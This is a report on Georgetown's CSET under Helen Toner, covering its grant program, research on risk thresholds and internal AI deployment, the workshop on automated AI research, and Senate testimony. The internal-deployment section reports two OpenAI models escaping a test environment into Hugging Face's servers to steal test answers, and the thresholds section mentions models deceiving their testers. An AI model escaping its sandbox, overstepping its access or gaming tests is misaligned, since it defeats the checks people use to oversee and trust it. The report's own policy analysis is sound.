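The Berkeley project began with a commitment that 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to define thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, but no one had yet agreed how to do this. The European Union and 27 countries said they would also work on thresholds before the next summit, in France. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) set out how companies and governments could set these thresholds. They thanked FRG for supporting their "ongoing work in this space".

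They compared three kinds of threshold for regulating AI models. A threshold based on computing power is the most common first test, and both the EU and the Biden administration used one, but the amount of computation used to train a model is a limited indicator of what it can do. A threshold based on capability, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon, is closer to the concern but still leaves out how likely the harm is. A threshold based on estimated risk, which combines likelihood and severity, sounds best. For rare disasters, though, the estimates depend on debatable assumptions and tend to produce a wide range, when a regulator needs a specific cutoff.

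They advised accepting "good, not perfect" thresholds and leaving a margin of safety for errors. They also said companies should judge a new model by how much it adds to a risk compared with a suitable base case, such as what an attacker could do without it. The team applied its principles to weapons of mass destruction, misinformation and models that deceive the people testing them.

The first draft, in November 2024, covered malicious uses. After a second workshop, and with the EU drafting its own code of practice, the team extended the paper to harms such as discrimination and economic disruption. This answered the fair criticism that focusing on future catastrophes lets companies ignore damage their products already do, but it also made thresholds harder to set. Testers can check whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but the team's definition of an intolerable risk also includes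 "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", for which there is no obvious test.

Raman and colleagues recommended thresholds for some outcomes, but wrote that they did not "explicitly draw red lines". A government that adopted their approach would still have to decide how much risk to accept. That is arguably a decision for governments, and the paper gives them a method for making it.

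### Money and influence

FRG's stated aim is to improve understanding of technical issues in ways that help with policy questions. The Berkeley paper served that aim better than the Stanford study because it started from a decision that companies and governments had already said they would make. The Stanford study's findings were firmer, but an official would need someone to explain what to do with them.

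It is harder to show that any official has used the results. People from government took part in the Berkeley workshops, alongside academics, companies and campaigners. OpenMined's grant supported an initiative of the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies that New Zealand and France launched after the 2019 mosque shootings. These links to government make the work more likely to reach officials, but they don't show that it changed a rule or a decision.

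The program's cost is also unclear. CSET calls it a multimillion-dollar program and lists the grantees, but doesn't say how much each received or how much it has spent in total. If all nine had received the $750,000 maximum from the first two calls, the total would be $6.75 million, a small part of CSET's funding. Without the actual figures, outsiders can't judge whether the Stanford study was worth what it cost.

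Toner directs the program, and applicants dealt with its leadership, but CSET doesn't say who wrote the calls for proposals, who reviewed the submissions or who made the final decisions.

### AI that companies use internally

FRG's third call is about the risks of internal deployment, a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company. Grantable's *Foundational Research Grants*, a directory entry last updated in May 2025, lists this call with a maximum award of $1 million. If that is right, FRG raised its maximum award by a third. CSET still listed the call as "in progress" in July 2026, which could mean either that FRG was still choosing projects or that the projects were under way.

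The program took up companies' internal use of AI early. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argued that the most advanced systems would first be used inside the companies that built them, and that governance of such use appeared to be absent. Kwon and Casper (2026) found that some frontier AI regulations enacted or proposed in 2025 covered only systems released outside the company, and that vague wording in others could leave internal systems uncovered. Companies can use a model for weeks or months before the public hears of it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

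In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test's answers. One of the two had not yet been cleared for release. Fortune (2026) reported that most governments had so far resisted mandatory rules on AI companies' internal safeguards.

Toner, by then head of the Georgetown University center, wrote in the same magazine that companies' internal use of their models was "an enormous blind spot" in AI policy. She proposed that companies also run their pre-release tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on their best internal models. Later, governments could borrow practices from other industries. For example, bank regulators station examiners inside major banks, and several industries have to report accidents so that others can learn from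 them.

It isn't clear that the quarterly tests would have prevented this incident. It happened during a test, and more testing helps only if the test environment is secure. One of the two models was also already public. Accident reporting is more relevant here. Toner pointed out that people knew about the breach only because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose it. Her article cited no research from FRG, and in July 2026 CSET's list of grantees still included no project on internal deployment.

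## Running the center since September 2025

Dewey Murdick ran CSET for about four and a half years, roughly twice as long as Matheny. In that time the center won its second large grant from Open Philanthropy, set up FRG and stayed at around 50 people. In September 2025 CSET announced that Toner would succeed him as interim executive director from September 2. CSET praised Murdick in the announcement but gave no reason for his departure.

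Toner held the interim post for nine months and announced on June 4, 2026, that it had become permanent. Earlier documents, including her Senate testimony that April, call her interim. CSET's *Our Team* staff list and her Georgetown University profile now give her title as executive director.

Toner described the job as helping a 50-person organization work together, in a Fast Company interview that CSET excerpted under the title *Helen Toner wants to be the people's voice*. CSET has analysis, data, operations and external affairs teams. In July 2026 its staff list had 49 people, not counting affiliates and non-resident fellows. The head of the analysis team, Cara LaPointe, was also new, having joined in the fall of 2025.

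### More competition

When Schneider asked on ChinaTalk whether she would overhaul CSET, Toner joked that a new boss's first job is to reorganize, then said she wanted to keep the center's independence and its reliance on data. She also wanted to make greater use of its China specialists, because other think tanks had adopted so much of CSET's approach that it now had to show what only it could do. RAND, under Matheny, was already researching artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches human experts across most fields.

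Schneider pointed out that CSET also competes with individuals using language models. With these models, he could make in two hours a data visualization that he once assumed would take CSET's staff and budget. Toner replied that a larger team can check its results and compare different models on the same task. Her answer is convincing for a dataset of thousands of military contracts, where one error could spread through every later finding, but less so for routine translation from Chinese, which anyone can now get from a chatbot.

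She was less certain about how to reach policymakers. CSET was considering videos, and some of its researchers were keen to build a personal following online, though colleagues from the intelligence world dreaded the idea. Older methods still seemed to work. Officials liked sending each other links to CSET papers because their own agencies' reports were often classified. Toner also said that an agency she didn't name had told CSET that the center's short explainer on "generative AI" and related terms directly influenced the wording of an important policy document.

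### "Frontier AI" instead of AGI

Toner also had to decide how much of the center's time to spend on the most advanced AI. She said she had her "feet in two worlds". She came from the AI safety community, where many people expect AGI within a few years and fear the consequences, but most of her staff were not "AGI-pilled", or convinced AGI was coming soon. CSET had studied how models improve with scale and how testers try to make them misbehave, but it had not published anything like the forecasts in which AI transforms the world by 2027.

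Her solution was to expand the work under the name "frontier AI", because she thought AGI was a messy and contested concept. A few years earlier, there had also been a huge gap between the systems researchers could test and the ones that worried the safety community. That gap had narrowed, she said, so researchers could now study existing systems and extrapolate, which suited CSET's methods. She didn't mention it, but the name also suits researchers who think AGI is decades away, since they can still study today's best models.

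A CSET team that follows Chinese technology had already published several reports arguing that China was pursuing AGI aggressively and by more varied routes than US companies. In September 2025, however, Toner told Wiblin that she saw little evidence that China's leaders shared Silicon Valley's belief that AGI was imminent. Both views could be right, since a government can fund research into something it doesn't expect soon, but officials who heard only one might judge the threat quite differently depending on which they heard.

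### Will progress stay jagged?

In October 2025, Toner gave a talk in Berkeley called *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. She argued that AI progress may stay "jagged", with AI getting very good at some tasks while remaining poor at others that look no harder to people. In 2024, for example, the best models could answer about half of a set of PhD-level questions but had trouble determining whether two lines crossed once or twice.

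She gave several reasons why this might last. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks where success is easy to check, such as mathematics and coding, but not on business strategy. Some jobs depend on knowledge that nobody can paste into a prompt. Her example was a CSET colleague who manages the center's finances through Georgetown's awkward online portals and has to know whom to call when the guidance is out of date. People can still trick models fairly easily, which is a bigger problem for an army than for a laboratory. A lot of work is also physical or goes better in person.

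Toner thought jagged progress could be very disruptive, and that AI might still surpass people at everything in the long run. But she wanted more attention to the order in which abilities arrive, since that affects who gains power and who has to deal with the results. For instance, if defensive uses of AI might lag behind harmful ones, it makes sense to work on the defensive uses now rather than wait for better models.

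On ChinaTalk she went further, saying jaggedness would slow AI progress. If an automated researcher could make ten years of progress in six months, a government would have no time to set up a commission, read its report and debate a bill in the next session. With jagged progress, she thought, there would be time to experiment and adapt. She wasn't certain, and she told Wiblin that gradual development was her "best hope", so her forecast is close to what she wants.

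Toner's evidence supports her description of AI as uneven better than her conclusion about how long the unevenness will last. She noted in the Berkeley talk that AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet when Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small shop for employees, Claude passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. It also sold metal objects at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. These examples fit the pattern she described, with excellent results where success is easy to check and odd failures in ordinary work. But she chose them herself, and they only show what AI was like in 2025.

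Much AI research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results, which poses a difficulty for her conclusion. If AI becomes very good at that work, progress could speed up even while models remain bad at navigating a university's finance system. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies said in a signed letter that their companies were close to fully automating AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined the letter's case and made 23 recommendations to prepare for such automation. AI company employees may have an interest in exaggerating how advanced their work is, but the signatories also asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" that work through international coordination, which they would be unlikely to do if they only wanted to generate excitement.

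### The workshop on automated AI research

CSET had held a workshop on this question in July 2025, two months before Toner took over. The subject also matters to the center's work on China. Toner told Wiblin that a "race" implies a finish line, and that people who talk about a race for AGI usually take that line to be the first AI that can improve itself. Without a finish line, the United States and China are in a long competition, and taking big risks to get slightly ahead makes much less sense.

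The closed-door workshop lasted a day and a half and included people from AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Toner helped organize it and write the paper that followed in January 2026. She had 13 coauthors, most from outside CSET, including a researcher from the AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid AI progress. Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a "normal technology", also took part.

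In *When AI Builds AI* (2026), Toner, Beers and colleagues reported that companies were already using their best models to build better ones, often before releasing them. One participant had used internal tools to generate around a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. The group thought the main dangers of further automation were that people would understand less of the research and have less time to respond to its results.

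Participants disagreed about how far automation would go. The paper describes four possibilities:

- Explosion: AI does more and more of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and humans drop out of the process.
- Fizzle: AI does more and more of the research, but the improvements get smaller and AI's abilities level off fairly early.
- Bottlenecks: AI speeds up some tasks, such as coding, but overall progress is limited by the tasks it can't do.
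- An expanding pie: as AI takes over old tasks, progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only humans can do.

They also disagreed about what would follow outside the companies. Some thought it obvious that an AI able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, before it could do much in fields such as biomedicine or manufacturing. In that case, large effects elsewhere would come some time after automation inside the companies, and governments could use the delay to respond.

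More evidence might not settle the argument, because observers can interpret the same result differently. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, one sees a basic limit on its intelligence, while another sees a software problem that someone will soon fix, causing progress to jump. When AI takes over another research task, one sees the start of an explosion, while another thinks the task was simply easy. This complicates Toner's case for "frontier AI", which depended on researchers being able to extrapolate from current systems. CSET can collect better data, but the data may not persuade anyone on the most important question until it is too late to prepare.

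Toner and colleagues still thought the data was worth having. They suggested measuring how well models handle long or messy tasks, and tracking how companies divide their research budgets between staff and AI. They also suggested watching for a growing gap between the models companies use internally and the ones they release. They knew of no existing tests for the most advanced research skills, such as coming up with ideas and setting direction.

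The participants broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and that governments should start preparing, but did not settle on strong policy recommendations. The paper offers options, mostly for getting more information out of companies. Governments could request or require disclosure, and could protect employees who report dangers that don't involve breaking the law. Some participants with government experience warned that companies already shared useful information informally, and that strict requirements might put their lawyers in charge of what to share. That risk is real, but companies that share informally can stop when the information becomes embarrassing.

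### The Senate hearing

Toner took up the same subject on April 22, 2026, at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation. The committee's immediate concern was distillation, or using one AI model's answers to train another. Companies do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But Anthropic had reported that three Chinese firms used more than 24,000 accounts to collect material from its models in over 16 million exchanges.

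In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) accepted that Chinese companies were using distillation to catch up but warned against focusing on it. Distillation can help a rival with training data, but it can't copy a whole model. Someone who steals a model's weights gets all its capabilities without the months of research or the cost of training. Toner also wrote that Chinese researchers were "genuinely innovative", so it would be a mistake to base policy on the idea that all their progress came from theft.

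She made seven recommendations, including that the Justice Department clarify that AI companies can work together against distillation and other misuse without breaking antitrust law. She also said the government should push companies to improve their cybersecurity and consider removing legal obstacles to vetting employees with access to secrets. But she wanted "a scalpel" for this rather than a set of measures against immigrants, an argument she had also made to the US-China commission in 2019.

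In a section headed "An Aside", which went well beyond theft, Toner argued that private companies were building a technology of great strategic importance with little visibility for Congress or the White House. She wanted them to disclose their test results, the goals they train models to pursue, and how far they had automated their own research, citing the workshop paper on the last point. She argued that most of this information, unlike the details of how companies build their models, would be of little use to a competitor. She also supported a whistleblower bill sponsored by the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley.

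Some senators were already thinking along these lines. IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, questioned whether the government should help protect companies that might be working against the American people. When Dick Durbin, a Democrat, asked about a larger government role in developing AI, Toner called the mismatch between AI's importance and the government's involvement "truly unprecedented".

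### How much has changed

Toner adapted the Senate testimony from what she had told a House subcommittee in May 2025. That month she also gave a talk on how far AI could improve AI, and FRG's call for research on companies' internal use of their models was already open. The center's turn toward frontier AI therefore began before her appointment, though she was closely involved from the start.

It has since become official policy, but only as one priority among several. After the change of leadership, Toner and her colleagues reviewed the center's strategy. In CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026), she named four areas for the coming year: the US and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI in national security, the security and governance of frontier AI, and Project ATLAS, which extends the center's Map of Science by using language models to find emerging fields in research papers.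 Three of the four continue work that CSET was known for before she took over.

The letter also gives the studies of Chinese military contracts more space than anything on frontier AI. In mid-2026 CSET's *Reports* page still listed the center's main subjects as the foundations of AI, its uses in cybersecurity and national security, policy tools, and biotechnology. Toner had told ChinaTalk that she was hiring someone to work on frontier AI, but none of the job descriptions on the July staff list mentions the subject. The descriptions are brief, so the person may be listed under a general title.

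The change is easier to see in Toner's own work. Besides the workshop paper and the testimony, she wrote the July 2026 Fortune article on internal deployment. She also commented in the press on a government intervention over Anthropic's models and on the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Most of the center's researchers still work on chips, cybersecurity, the workforce, biotechnology and the Chinese military, but people who know CSET mainly through its director could easily think that frontier AI is now its main subject.
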